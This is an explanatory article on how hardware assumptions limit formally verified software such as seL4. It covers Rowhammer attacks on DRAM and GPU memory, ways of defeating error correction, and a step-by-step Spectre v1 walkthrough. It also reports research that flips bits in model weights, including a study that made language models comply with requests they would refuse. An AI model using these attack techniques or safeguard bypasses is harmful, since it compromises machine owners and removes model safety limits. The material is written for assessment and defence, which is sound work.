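# Hardware and physical attacks beneath verified software

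## What a software proof assumes about the machine

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a system meets a written specification. Unlike testing, which tries a program on some inputs, a proof covers all of them. Researchers have produced such proofs for operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code, so buyers can now get software that comes with a proof.

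A software proof is about a mathematical model, but the software runs on a physical machine. Engineers designed the machine's processor for speed, its memory stores bits as electric charges, and people the buyer has never met built it, shipped it and may operate it. Every software proof assumes that the machine behaves in a certain way, which is called the hardware assumption. Where this assumption fails, an attacker can read or change data even if the code has no errors.

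The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is an operating-system kernel that contains only the functions that need full control of the processor. Drivers, file systems and applications run outside it, and the kernel keeps them apart. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. The first proof covered 8,500 lines of C and took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script. The team completed it on 29 July 2009.

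### From specification to machine code

The proof begins with a specification, which describes in formal logic how the kernel responds to every request. Refinement connects this specification to the code. A lower-level description refines a higher-level one if the higher one allows everything the lower one can do. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a paper on automating seL4 proofs with language models, describes the chain from an abstract specification to an executable one and then to the C code.

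The C code still has to be compiled, and compilers have bugs, so a separate set of tools compares the compiler's output with the C code and proves that the two have the same meaning. Because refinement carries through each step, anything proved about the specification also holds for the binary.

This main result, functional correctness, does not show that the specification is any good. The seL4 project's summary of its proofs lists three further security theorems: integrity (no application changes data without authorisation), availability (no application interferes with another's access to resources), and confidentiality (no application learns another's information without permission). Not every processor has the same proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by seL4's verification leaders, announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm only in August 2026.

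All these theorems share one form:

*If the hardware satisfies H, then property P holds.*

When H is false, the theorem is still true, but we can't use it to conclude anything about P. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) makes this point. A proof is a deduction about a model, but "this server is secure" is a claim about the world and needs observation to support it. The paper's example is Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. It violates the assumption, so natural that the model leaves it unstated, that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. The theorems about seL4 remain true, but a machine vulnerable to Rowhammer is still insecure.

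Few people read the condition. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The condition is hard to understand even for specialists. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to teach it.

### seL4's assumptions, one at a time

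The original paper, Klein (2009), assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and said "we prove everything else". A binary check has since removed the need to trust the compiler on architectures that support the check. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven remaining assumptions. All except the one about side channels underlie functional correctness. The security theorems depend on functional correctness, so a failure in any of these six assumptions can invalidate both.

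The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm are correct. These lines handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware. The seL4 (2026) release notes for version 16.0.0 describe a mistake in this area. The kernel failed to keep a processor register separate when switching between threads, so one thread could overwrite another's value. The flaw reached verified Arm configurations because the proof assumes that switching works correctly.

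A software proof assumes that the processor works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. If the hardware is buggy, or if someone makes it misbehave through radiation, overclocking or Rowhammer, then, as Heiser points out, the proof no longer guarantees how the software will behave.

**Hardware management.** Caches hold fast copies of memory, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) holds recent translations from a program's addresses to physical ones. The proof leaves both out and assumes that the kernel manages them correctly. This assumption failed on 32-bit Arm, where, until the July 2026 release, a request to maintain the cache for a page no longer in use could crash the kernel in verified configurations. The seL4 notes list the flaw as critical, though the caller needed rights that the project's two standard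 frameworks for building systems do not give to components.

**Boot code.** The proof assumes that the kernel is already loaded correctly in memory and in a consistent state. It does not cover the roughly 1,200 lines of kernel code that run before that point, and no proof about a kernel covers the machine's firmware, which runs earlier still. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project that most server firmware is based on, and warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

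The virtual memory mechanism that separates programs from one another has a full proof. But the kernel's own memory accesses also go through virtual memory, and for these the developers listed by hand the conditions under which memory behaves normally. The computer checks that the kernel meets those conditions, but it cannot check that the list is complete.

**Direct memory access (DMA).** A disk controller or network card can read and write memory without going through the processor, so it could overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or access only the memory they should. In practice, justifying that assumption means verifying their drivers too. A hardware unit called the IOMMU can restrict a device to part of memory, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* notes that none of the proofs covers it.

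**Side channels.** A side channel reveals a secret through timing, power use or emissions instead of through the program's output. seL4's confidentiality proof assumes that its model includes every channel through which information can flow, but the seL4 developers state that it does not. The proof covers storage inside the kernel and leaves out timing.

This last assumption matters only for confidentiality, because a leak doesn't stop the kernel from behaving as specified or let one program change another's data. Someone who needs only integrity, say for a controller whose commands are not secret, can ignore side channels unless the system holds a password or key that an intruder could steal and use to issue commands the system would accept as legitimate.

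A model can omit hardware state as well as timing. In late 2012 the team behind the confidentiality proof warned that a processor might contain registers that the kernel never reads or clears, which two programs could use to pass messages. According to Murray and van Oorschot, Anna Lyons found such a channel within a month, on the processor the proof was about. The model omitted the register because the kernel never used it.

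The seL4 project knows of no functional-correctness defect in proved code since 2009, after more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of code that the proofs assume to be correct. Version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, resulted from an audit of that code, and the seL4 developers credit Anthropic with reporting some of the issues.

Some of these assumptions can be eliminated. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, against a detailed model of a RISC-V computer. The work took 102 days, with AI agents writing most of the proofs. It covers boot code, assembly, address translation and DMA, all of which seL4's proofs assume to be correct. It exposed ten kernel bugs, including a missing cache instruction that could let a new program execute stale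 code from an earlier one, and a boot-time setting that was wrong for hardware following the specification. Both of these bugs are in areas that seL4's proofs do not cover.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich still trust the hardware model. They tested it against an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor, checking that the model allowed every result they observed. Such tests cover only a sample of behaviour, so they can miss errors in the model. The official RISC-V model they started from had an error that let one processor core revive a memory mapping another had just deleted. Their theorem also does not rule out leaks between processes.

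### The layers beneath the program

Software proofs usually stop at the instruction set architecture (ISA), which specifies what each processor instruction computes but not how long it takes. The microarchitecture is the layer below, and includes the caches, predictors and buffers that make a processor fast and that the ISA does not describe. Designers write it as a circuit description, which specifies how every register changes from one clock tick to the next. Kunz and Stoffel, in *Microarchitectures as Root-of-Trust in Computing Systems*, call this description the point of reference for the final checks before manufacture. The physical device is the lowest layer.

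When a program loads a number from memory, the ISA specifies only that a register receives the value last written at that address. In the microarchitecture, the processor first checks its cache for a copy. Finding one is faster than going to memory, and another program with a precise clock can detect the difference. The processor may also use speculative execution, performing the load on a guess and discarding the result if the guess was wrong. Spectre attacks recover secrets from the traces that this discarded work leaves in the cache. At the circuit level, a design mistake or a deliberate addition can change what the load does. At the device level, the number is a pattern of charge, which heat, radiation or an unsteady supply voltage can disturb.

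A processor can follow its ISA and still leak information. Kunz and Stoffel point out that timing channels don't change any result the ISA defines, so conventional checking, which compares results, misses them. Hardware is also hard, and sometimes impossible, to repair after sale, so software then has to compensate for its flaws. The seL4 (2018) notes for version 9.0.0 list new kernel defences against the related processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

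A software proof also doesn't cover a processor that departs from its ISA. seL4's binary check relies on formal specifications of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets, but Heiser stresses that nothing guarantees a given chip implements them correctly.

### Ranking attackers by access

No machine faces every attack. Sorting attackers by the access they need is useful because a machine's owner usually knows something about who has access to it.

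The least demanding attacks require only the ability to run code on the machine or, in some cases, to send it messages over a network. A customer who rents space on a shared server is allowed to run code on it. Attacks on memory and on speculative execution are of this kind. They are easy to repeat, because a method that works on one machine may work on thousands of the same model.

An attacker who can touch the machine has more ways to attack it. They can put a probe on the memory wiring, disturb the voltage to cause a fault (a wrong value or a skipped operation), or hold an antenna near the chip while it handles a key. Such attacks may be far-fetched for a device in a locked room, but the owner of a payment card, games console or car may be the attacker. Cloud computing has made this kind of access more common, since the operator of a data centre can touch every customer's machine. In response,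 chip makers offer trusted execution environments, which are protected regions of a processor meant to keep data safe even from that operator.

Altering the equipment before it arrives takes the most preparation. A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuit during design or manufacture. An implant is a malicious component or modification added after the chips are made. Few organisations can do this, but those that can might alter every unit in a production run. The buyer's on-site precautions come too late to prevent such changes.

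The ranks overlap. An attacker needs physical access to plug a rogue device into a port, but a network card taken over remotely can abuse the same direct access to memory. Kunz and Stoffel recommend writing down a threat model that pairs what is to be protected with a profile of the attacker. Their profiles range from an ordinary user program, through a hostile circuit block bought from a third party, to someone injecting faults with a laser.

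An assessor of a particular system first checks which property was proved, for which processor and in which configuration. The assessment can end there if the required property was not proved for that system. For example, seL4's configuration list gives only functional correctness for 64-bit x86 processors, so a buyer who chose seL4 for its confidentiality proof does not have that proof on a 64-bit x86 server. Heiser adds that the proofs cover a single processor core.

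The assessor next considers the conditions of use. Murray and van Oorschot note that the confidentiality theorem they examined requires the owner to switch off device interrupts to applications, which would be impractical for many systems. The assessor then keeps the assumptions that are relevant to the property in question and asks who can access the machine.

It makes sense to examine the hardware only after that, beginning with attacks that need the least access. The first checks are whether memory keeps what software wrote and whether the processor leaks information through speculation or timing. If outsiders can touch the machine, the next checks are the protection of encrypted servers, resistance to induced faults, and leakage through power and emissions. The origin of the chips comes after that. Where a test leaves too much doubt, the remaining options are a proof about the hardware,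 tighter control over its manufacture, or an honest estimate of the risk.

### A floor under the total risk

Software proofs are becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Those theorems also rest on assumptions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they apply to inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment. Still, the trend raises the practical question of how much safer a machine becomes as its software comes close to being free of bugs.

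Let *s* be the chance that an attacker breaks in through software over some fixed period, say a year, and *h* the chance of a breach through hardware. The machine stays safe only if both routes fail. If the two are independent, that happens with probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*), so

breach probability = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*) = *h* + *s*(1 − *h*).

The last term is never negative. The total is therefore at least *h*, however good the software becomes, and equals *h* when *s* is zero. This remainder is the residual risk. Take *h* = 0.02, a figure chosen for illustration, and let the software improve:

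| Software risk *s* | Total risk | Share that flawless software would leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.314 | 6% |
| 0.10 | 0.118 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 67% |
| 0.001 | 0.021 | 95% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, software risk falls by a factor of 300, but total risk falls by a factor of only 15. At the bottom, removing the last software flaw would reduce total risk by about 0.001, while halving the hardware risk would reduce it by about ten times as much. Software risk matters more at the top, so someone running ordinary, unverified software has little reason to worry about laser attacks.

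Even if the two routes are not independent, the total lies between the larger of *s* and *h* and their sum, so *h* remains a floor. But the formula treats *h* as fixed while *s* falls, and attackers choose their route. If good software pushes them towards the hardware and *h* rises to 0.05, the total at *s* = 0.001 is 0.051, more than double the figure in the table. Good software can also lower *h*, because many hardware attacks begin with hostile code on the machine, and sound software makes it harder to get that code running. Some breaches need a weakness in both software and hardware, such as a hijacked driver plus a device with free access to memory, and don't fit neatly into either *s* or *h*. For an owner of ten thousand identical servers, one flaw in the processor design is present in all of them at once.

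Murray and van Oorschot doubt that anyone can assign trustworthy probabilities to security without large amounts of data to check them against. Such data are scarce for *h*, so it is safer to use the formula to decide where to focus effort than to make forecasts.

### Two meanings of "cannot close"

The common claim that proof cannot close the hardware gap is true in two different senses, which call for different remedies.

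A proof about software alone cannot rule out attacks that depend on hardware behavior missing from its model. Timing leaks are the standard example, because a model without time cannot show their absence. The remedy is to prove more, using a more detailed model. In 2021, Gernot Heiser and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on seL4, discussed on the project's mailing list how much of this was possible. Klein explained that software can close many timing channels without detailed knowledge of the hardware, provided the documentation shows which instructions might disturb hidden state and the processor offers a way to partition or reset that state. This approach is called time protection. Undocumented registers defeat it, since nobody working purely in software can be sure of having found them all. Heiser wanted a hardware-software contract that specifies everything software can rely on the hardware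 to do, including what the hardware may leak. Engineers would then prove, from the circuit description, that every register is either part of the documented state or cleared by the reset.

No proof can close the gap between a processor's design and the physical chip. Even a theorem about every gate describes only the design, and the chip may not behave as designed because of a manufacturing defect, a substituted part or a cosmic ray passing through it. The seL4 developers accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and must be validated by other means. Those means are measurement, inspection and control over who handles the hardware.

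Defences often need both proof and measurement. A designer might prove that a processor resets itself whenever its voltage sensor reports a value outside the safe range, but an engineer has to measure whether the sensor on a given board reacts before the damage occurs.

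## Checking whether memory keeps what was written

Rowhammer breaks the assumption that memory changes only when something writes to it. An attacker can carry it out just by running a program on the machine, whereas attacks that use lasers or devices inserted between the processor and its memory require physical access to the hardware.

### How one row disturbs another

Main memory is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit in a cell, as charge on a tiny capacitor. The cells form large grids called banks, and all the cells in a row share a control wire. To read one cell, the memory controller has to activate its whole row by raising the voltage on the wire and copying the row into a buffer, where reads and writes take place. It has to close that row before it can use another in the same bank.

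Capacitors leak, so the controller also refreshes every row, typically once every 64 milliseconds. Between refreshes, each cell's charge has to stay on the right side of a threshold. Every activation disturbs the voltage slightly and makes cells in nearby rows leak faster. A single activation is harmless, but a program that activates the same row many thousands of times between refreshes can drain a weak cell next to it. The next refresh then restores the wrong value, and the program has changed a bit in a row it never addressed. Berger and Naseredini, in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, trace the problem to cost, because manufacturers make DRAM cheap by packing its cells tightly, and tighter packing couples them more strongly.

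Whether an attack works depends on how many activations fit between two refreshes. Closing one row and opening another takes about 50 nanoseconds, so the limit is

64 ms ÷ 50 ns = 1,280,000 activations.

The number of activations needed to flip a bit has fallen with each generation of memory. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues put it at about 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for its successor DDR4, and as few as 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones. Between refreshes, an attacker can make about nine times as many activations as necessary on DDR3 and 128 times as many on DDR4. GDDR6, a type of graphics memory, refreshes every 32 ms and has a row cycle of 46.75 ns, which allows about 684,000 activations between refreshes. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured thresholds of 12,300 to 15,800 on four GDDR6 cards.

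### From one flipped bit to the whole machine

A random bit flip is more likely to crash a program than to help an attacker. Attackers therefore aim at page tables, which are stored in DRAM and translate a program's addresses into physical ones. A kernel uses these tables to keep programs out of each other's memory, because a program can reach a piece of physical memory only if one of its table entries points there.

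Each page table entry holds the number of a physical page. If one bit flips, the entry points to a different page. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found nine usable flips on a graphics card, which moved the target by between 16 MB and 32 GB. The attacker arranges memory so that the new target is another of the attacker's own page tables. The attacker's program can then edit its own address translations and point them at any memory.

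A verified kernel offers no protection here. It wrote the correct entry, and its proof assumes that the entry stayed correct.

Most flips are in the wrong place for a page-table attack. Only 9 of the 34 flips in GPUBreach and 9.2% of those found by Hu and colleagues were usable, so an attack that produces more flips is faster and more reliable. Rowhammer can also reveal data without any page table. Whether a cell flips depends partly on the bits stored around it, and the RAMBleed attack used this to infer the contents of neighbouring rows.

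### Refreshing faster and refreshing selectively

Memory cannot be refreshed often enough to stop this attack. Halving the refresh window to 32 ms halves the number of activations an attacker can make to 640,000, which is still far too many. To keep it below 10,000, the controller would have to refresh every row every half a millisecond, 128 times as often as now. Refreshing already takes up a few percent of a memory chip's time, so 128 times as much would take more time than the chip has.

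Makers of DDR4 chips adopted targeted row refresh (TRR), in which the chip watches for rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip has space to track only a few rows, around 16 per bank in the trackers that researchers have studied. In 2020 the TRRespass attack overloaded the tracker with decoy rows, and bits flipped again on roughly 30% of modern DDR4 modules. Two years later Blacksmith activated the rows next to the victim more often than the decoys, which raised the number of flips to as many as 550,000 per gigabyte.

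DDR5 seemed to have fixed this until Meyer, Jattke and colleagues published *Phoenix* (2026). They studied chips from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer, and found that TRR followed a schedule spanning thousands of refreshes. Earlier attacks could not stay synchronised with so long a schedule. Phoenix detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing. It flipped bits on all 15 modules tested and took control of an ordinary desktop system in as little as 109 seconds. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the flips on the test machines and slowed programs by about 8%. A faster refresh can therefore still help when a chip has other defences, but it does not guarantee protection against a better attack.

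### How error correction can write the wrong word

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds extra bits so that memory can repair or detect a small number of flips. The usual kind corrects one flip in a word and detects two. The simplest code with this property stores a single bit as four copies, so that the only valid words are 0000 and 1111. Suppose the stored word is 0000:

| Word read | Flips | Response |
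|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | Accept as 0 |
| 0001 | 1 | Repair to 0000 |
| 0011 | 2 | Report an error, since both valid words are equally close |
| 0111 | 3 | "Repair" to 1111 |

In the last row, the decoder follows its rule, returns the opposite of what the program wrote, and records a successful repair. Practical codes need much less extra space, commonly eight check bits for every 64 bits of data. Two valid words in these codes can differ in as few as four places, so three flips can leave a word one flip away from the wrong valid word. The decoder then flips the fourth bit and returns the wrong word.

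Researchers had used multiple bit flips to defeat ECC on DDR3 by 2019 and on DDR4 servers by 2025. The Phoenix attack worked despite the error correction built into DDR5 chips. A stronger code such as Chipkill, which can correct errors even when a whole memory chip fails, makes an attacker flip more bits but uses more storage and bandwidth.

### Keeping rows apart and counting activations

Disturbance fades quickly with distance, so another defence leaves unused guard rows around the data it protects. A system called CATT puts them between the kernel's memory and that of ordinary programs. ZebRAM puts them between all rows of data, which is safer but uses much more memory. With one guard row after each data row, half the memory is usable, and with four, only a fifth is. CATT needs fewer guard rows, but it relies on programs being able to hammer only their own rows. An attack called PTHammer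 got around that by making the processor read the kernel's page tables over and over on the program's behalf.

With per-row activation counting (PRAC), the chip counts activations for every row, so decoys can't overflow the tracker. When a count reaches a set limit, the chip signals the memory controller to pause and issue a refresh management (RFM) command, which gives the chip time to refresh the neighbours. The limit has to be below the number of activations that flips the weakest cell.

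PRAC needs new memory chips and a controller that supports it, so it can't protect machines already in use. RFM is already in the DDR5 standard, but Hu and colleagues cite studies showing that current processors with DDR5 don't use it. Counting activations also ignores how long each row stays open, and holding rows open for longer can flip bits, an effect called RowPress. PRAC is still the most convincing of these defences in principle.

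### Attacks on graphics memory

Graphics cards, which run much of the world's AI, have their own DRAM. This memory is harder to attack because it takes up to four times as long to respond as a processor's and refreshes more often. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, overcame this by running many threads in parallel. They found eight bit flips in four banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. All eight were single-bit flips, which ECC can correct, and NVIDIA advised customers to turn ECC on. Many had it off because on this card it takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows work by up to 10%.

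Three more attacks had become public by early April 2026. For GDDRHammer, Hu and colleagues worked out which rows physically surround a victim, then timed their activations for the part of each refresh interval that TRR doesn't sample. Bits flipped on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards, with 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. None flipped on eight cards of the newer Ada generation. A program on the graphics card could read and write all of the host computer's memory after 63 seconds on average.

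GeForge corrupts the page directory, one level above the page tables. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, and Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports 202 on an RTX A6000.

GPUBreach goes further because it works even when the IOMMU, the unit that limits which memory a device can reach, is switched on. The graphics card can still write to a few buffers it shares with its driver. The driver did not check the values in these buffers, so by changing them Lin and colleagues made it write outside its own memory and obtained root access, or full control of the operating system. This last step exploits ordinary software bugs, and GPUBreach reports dozens of places where the driver failed to check such values. A driver proven to handle any input safely would have blocked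 this route to the host, though the attacker would still control the card.

GPUThor, made public in August 2026, greatly increased the number of flips. Graphics cards merge repeated requests for the same row, which had prevented anyone from copying Blacksmith's uneven patterns. The Toronto team found requests that the card does not merge. They also worked out that TRR in this memory acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals.

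GPUHammer activated the row next to its victim about once per refresh interval, or about 17,000 times in a 32 ms window. This only just exceeded the threshold for bit flips, so it flipped only the weakest cells. GPUThor reaches 110,000 activations, seven to nine times the threshold. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues measured between 72,768 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000 and 377,552 on the A5000. Gaining root access took about a minute on each of the four cards they tested, compared with almost 22 hours on the A6000 using the 2025 method.

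This many flips also undermines ECC, because some land in the same word by chance. If *N* flips fall at random among *W* words, the expected number of pairs sharing a word is about *N*²/2*W*. A bank of the A5000 has about 4.2 million 16-byte words and produced 23,597 flips on average, so the formula gives 66 double flips per bank. GPUThor reports an average of 77. For the A6000, the formula gives 12 and GPUThor reports 13. ECC had held up because flips were rare. The expected number of double flips grows with the square of *N*, so GDDRHammer's 95 flips per bank would give about 0.2 on an entire A6000.

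The team then turned ECC on, which they could do only on their own A6000. Hammering four banks caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, about one per hour. Each error stops all work on the card until someone resets it. They also found one triple flip that ECC silently "corrected" into a word with four wrong bits, which was enough to gain root access even with the IOMMU on. Double flips also worked when the IOMMU was off, because the driver takes about 10 ms to shut the card down after detecting an error, and in that time the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table. Preparation took four days and the final step under two minutes.

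Lin and colleagues infer from the pattern of errors that NVIDIA protects each 16 bytes of data with one byte of check bits. But detecting every double flip in 128 bits of data takes nine check bits, and a byte has only eight. So either the design is different or some double flips also go undetected.

News reports disagree about which cards are affected. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) states that the attack gained root access with ECC on for all four cards, but the paper shows this only for the A6000. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) names the right card but gives 11 uncorrectable errors from a single bank, where the published paper has 94 from four. Tom's Hardware presents it as a strength that GeForge works with the IOMMU disabled, when in fact it is a limitation. The papers support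 the following:

| Attack | Cards with flips | Cards tested without flips | ECC | IOMMU when attacking the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | RTX 3080, A100 | Off | Host not attacked |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 | 8 RTX 6000 Ada | Off | Off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | None reported | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Laptop RTX 3080, L4 | Off | On |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Laptop RTX 3080, A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, A30, several Ada workstation cards | Off on all four; also on for the A6000 | On for the triple flip, off for double flips |

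Lin and colleagues argue that triple flips would also get past the ECC on the A100, a server card used to train many AI models. But nobody in these studies has produced a flip on an A100, or on any other card with the stacked memory (HBM) it uses.

NVIDIA now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU and watching for memory errors. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among research institutions, NVIDIA's guidance is that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. The triple-flip result gives some reason to doubt that the IOMMU can block the route completely, although it is based on a single flip on a single card.

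### Flips in AI model weights

An attacker can do damage without controlling the machine. An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, and GPUHammer showed that changing one bit of one weight can ruin the model. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format with one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten bits for the remaining digits. The highest exponent bit is worth 16, so switching it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277, which outweighs everything else in the calculation.

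Lin and colleagues tried this on five image classifiers, with the attacker and the victim taking turns on the same card. One flip reduced each classifier's accuracy to below 1%, in one case from 80% to 0.1%. Coalson and colleagues' *PrisonBreak* (2025) instead used at most 25 targeted flips to make language models comply with requests they would normally refuse.

Checking the weights against a stored fingerprint would reveal such changes, provided the check is repeated while the model runs, since the weights can change after loading. GPUBreach evades even repeated checks by leaving the weights alone. Once the attack could write anywhere in the card's memory, it disabled a single branch instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library. The accuracy of five models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while running time changed by less than 7%. A proof about the library's original code would still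 be correct, but it would not apply to the altered code running on the card.

### A proof that separation works

There is now a theorem about guard rows, which gives them one advantage over ECC and TRR. Berger and Naseredini proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They started from a small programming language with assignments, conditions and loops, and changed only what happens when a program accesses memory.

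Normally, writing to a location produces one new memory state, identical to the old one except at that location. In this model, a write produces a probability distribution over possible memory states, because nearby locations may change too. Reads can also change nearby locations. Each location has a victim set, which contains the locations that an access to it might corrupt. A fault model specifies how likely each corruption is.

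By the theorem, if the protected data is laid out safely, Rowhammer does not affect it. After any number of steps, the protected locations, the remaining program and the sequence of memory accesses are, with probability 1, the same as on a machine without Rowhammer. This holds for every admissible fault model, including one that corrupts the whole victim set on every access, so there is no need to measure how often bits flip.

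The reasoning goes one step at a time. Suppose the protected memory is correct before the program's next access. That access is to a protected location, and the fault can change only that location's victim set, which contains no other protected location. The protected memory is therefore still correct afterwards, and the program continues as it should. The same argument applies to secrets. If a program leaks nothing to an observer of its protected behaviour on an ideal machine, it also leaks nothing to that observer under Rowhammer.

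Each part of this argument depends on a condition:

- Faults happen only when the program accesses memory, and they stay within the victim set.
- The victim set of a protected location contains no protected location.
- The program accesses only protected locations.
- The chance of a fault depends on the current contents of memory and the victim set, not on earlier accesses or the time.

The last condition is physically wrong, since Rowhammer works by draining charge over many accesses. Berger and Naseredini leave modelling access history to future work. This may not matter much, because the argument depends on where faults can occur, not how likely they are. The third condition is harder to meet in practice. On a real machine, other programs, the kernel and any device with direct memory access also activate rows, so all of them would have to avoid activating nearby rows.

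The disturbance radius, the greatest distance at which one row can affect another, determines the victim sets. Suppose an engineer measures it as two rows and places protected rows three apart. If the chip can actually flip bits three rows away, the first condition is false for that machine and the theorem does not apply. An attack called Half-Double has already caused flips beyond the immediate neighbours by combining accesses at different distances.

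The distance between rows also has to be measured physically, because memory chips rearrange rows internally and consecutively numbered rows may not be neighbours. On the RTX A6000, Hu and colleagues found that most flips came from rows numbered one to five away from the victim row, but some came from as far as 15. They could not tell how much of this spread came from rearrangement and how much from disturbance over longer distances. An engineer who spaced rows by number alone could leave two rows physically next to each other, with a guard row between them only in the numbering.

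### Testing a machine and reading the result

An assessor first finds out the memory's type and maker, whether ECC is on, and whether the IOMMU is active. The assessor can't rely on the defaults. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rented out GPUs with ECC off, and the provider used in GPUThor did not let customers turn it on.

The next step is to run the strongest published attacks on a machine that holds nothing important. ECC should be off at first, because it hides single flips, which are the best early sign of weakness. The test should fill memory with several data patterns, since some expose far more flips than others. The assessor then repeats the test with ECC on and watches the error counters. In the GPUThor tests, this led the A6000 to mark itself as eligible for replacement within 18 hours, after nine uncorrectable errors in one bank.

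Any bit flip shows that the hardware assumption is false for that machine. Finding no flips is much weaker evidence that the assumption holds, mainly because the result depends on the attack used. On the RTX A4500, GPUHammer's method found 19 flips in four banks and GPUThor's found 18,756, although the memory was equally weak both times. A card that passes today may fail once someone works out how its version of TRR behaves.

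Tests may also cover only part of a card's memory. GPUThor took 24 hours to test one bank, and the A6000 has 384, so testing them all one at a time would take more than a year. Lin and colleagues tested only one gigabyte of memory on most of the cards where they found no flips. Results from one card also don't reliably apply to another. The A10 showed no flips, even though it uses GDDR6 and the same graphics chip design as the A6000. In Hu and colleagues' study, one A6000 had no flips, and among the others, the worst had 17 times as many per gigabyte as the least affected.

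An owner of many machines can learn only a limited amount from testing a few. If *n* randomly chosen cards all pass, the share of vulnerable cards could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at 95% confidence. For the eight Ada cards, that limit is 31%, and it applies only to the attack used.

Monitoring can catch some of what testing misses, because a sudden rise in corrected errors may mean someone is hammering the memory. But Lin and colleagues found that NVIDIA's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the card's record of retired rows includes only errors that ECC recognised as uncorrectable. If ECC miscorrects a triple flip, the log shows a successful correction.

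## Checking what the processor leaks through speculation and timing

An attacker who can run code on the machine may learn a password or an encryption key by exploiting timing and speculation. Unlike Rowhammer, which error counters sometimes record, these attacks don't change any data.

### Timing the cache

Reading from the nearest cache takes about a nanosecond, and reading from main memory takes closer to a hundred. Programs that take turns on a core share its cache, and programs on different cores usually share a larger, slower one. A program can therefore time its own reads to find out what another program has just read.

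One method, Flush+Reload, needs memory that both the attacker and the victim can read, such as a shared library. The attacker removes a piece of that memory from the cache, waits, and then times a read of it. A fast read means the victim used that piece in the meantime. Prime+Probe works without shared memory. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data and later checks which data has become slow to read, because the victim's reads pushed it out.

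Caches move data in lines, usually of 64 bytes, so the attacker learns which line the victim used but not which byte. Older code for AES, a common encryption method, still leaked parts of the key this way because it looked up values in tables at positions that depended on the key. The survey *Transient-Execution Attacks* shows how Spectre and related attacks build on these earlier ones. They use the same measurement to obtain data that the victim program's logic should prevent it from reading.

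### Spectre version 1, step by step

Suppose a kernel routine has a table of 16 entries and lets programs ask for an entry by number. It checks that the number is below 16, reads the entry, and uses the value it finds to choose a position in a second table. The routine is correct. An attack on it goes like this:

1. The attacker calls the routine many times with valid numbers. The processor's branch predictor learns that the check always passes.
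2. The attacker then asks for a number far beyond the table, at a moment when the table's length is not in the cache. The processor needs about 100 nanoseconds to fetch the length, so it guesses that the check will pass and carries on. It reads the byte at the forbidden position, which is part of a secret. Say the byte is 83.
3. Still working on the guess, the processor uses 83 to choose a position in the second table and loads that line into the cache.
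4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the results and continues as if it had never read the byte. The line stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times all 256 possible positions. Number 83 is the fast one.

Repeating this with other numbers reads the rest of the secret, one byte at a time.

This reveals the whole byte only if the positions in the second table are at least a cache line apart. If they are only 8 bytes apart, eight values share a line, and the timing reveals only the upper five bits of the byte. In *TONTOU*, a 2026 paper on getting past the newest defences, Trujillo and Yan had this problem with the kernel code available to them. They recovered the lower three bits using a second piece of code that spread the values differently.

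### Why a correct program still leaks

A proof that the routine never uses an entry outside its table remains valid during this attack. The processor also complies with the ISA, because registers and memory end up exactly as specified.

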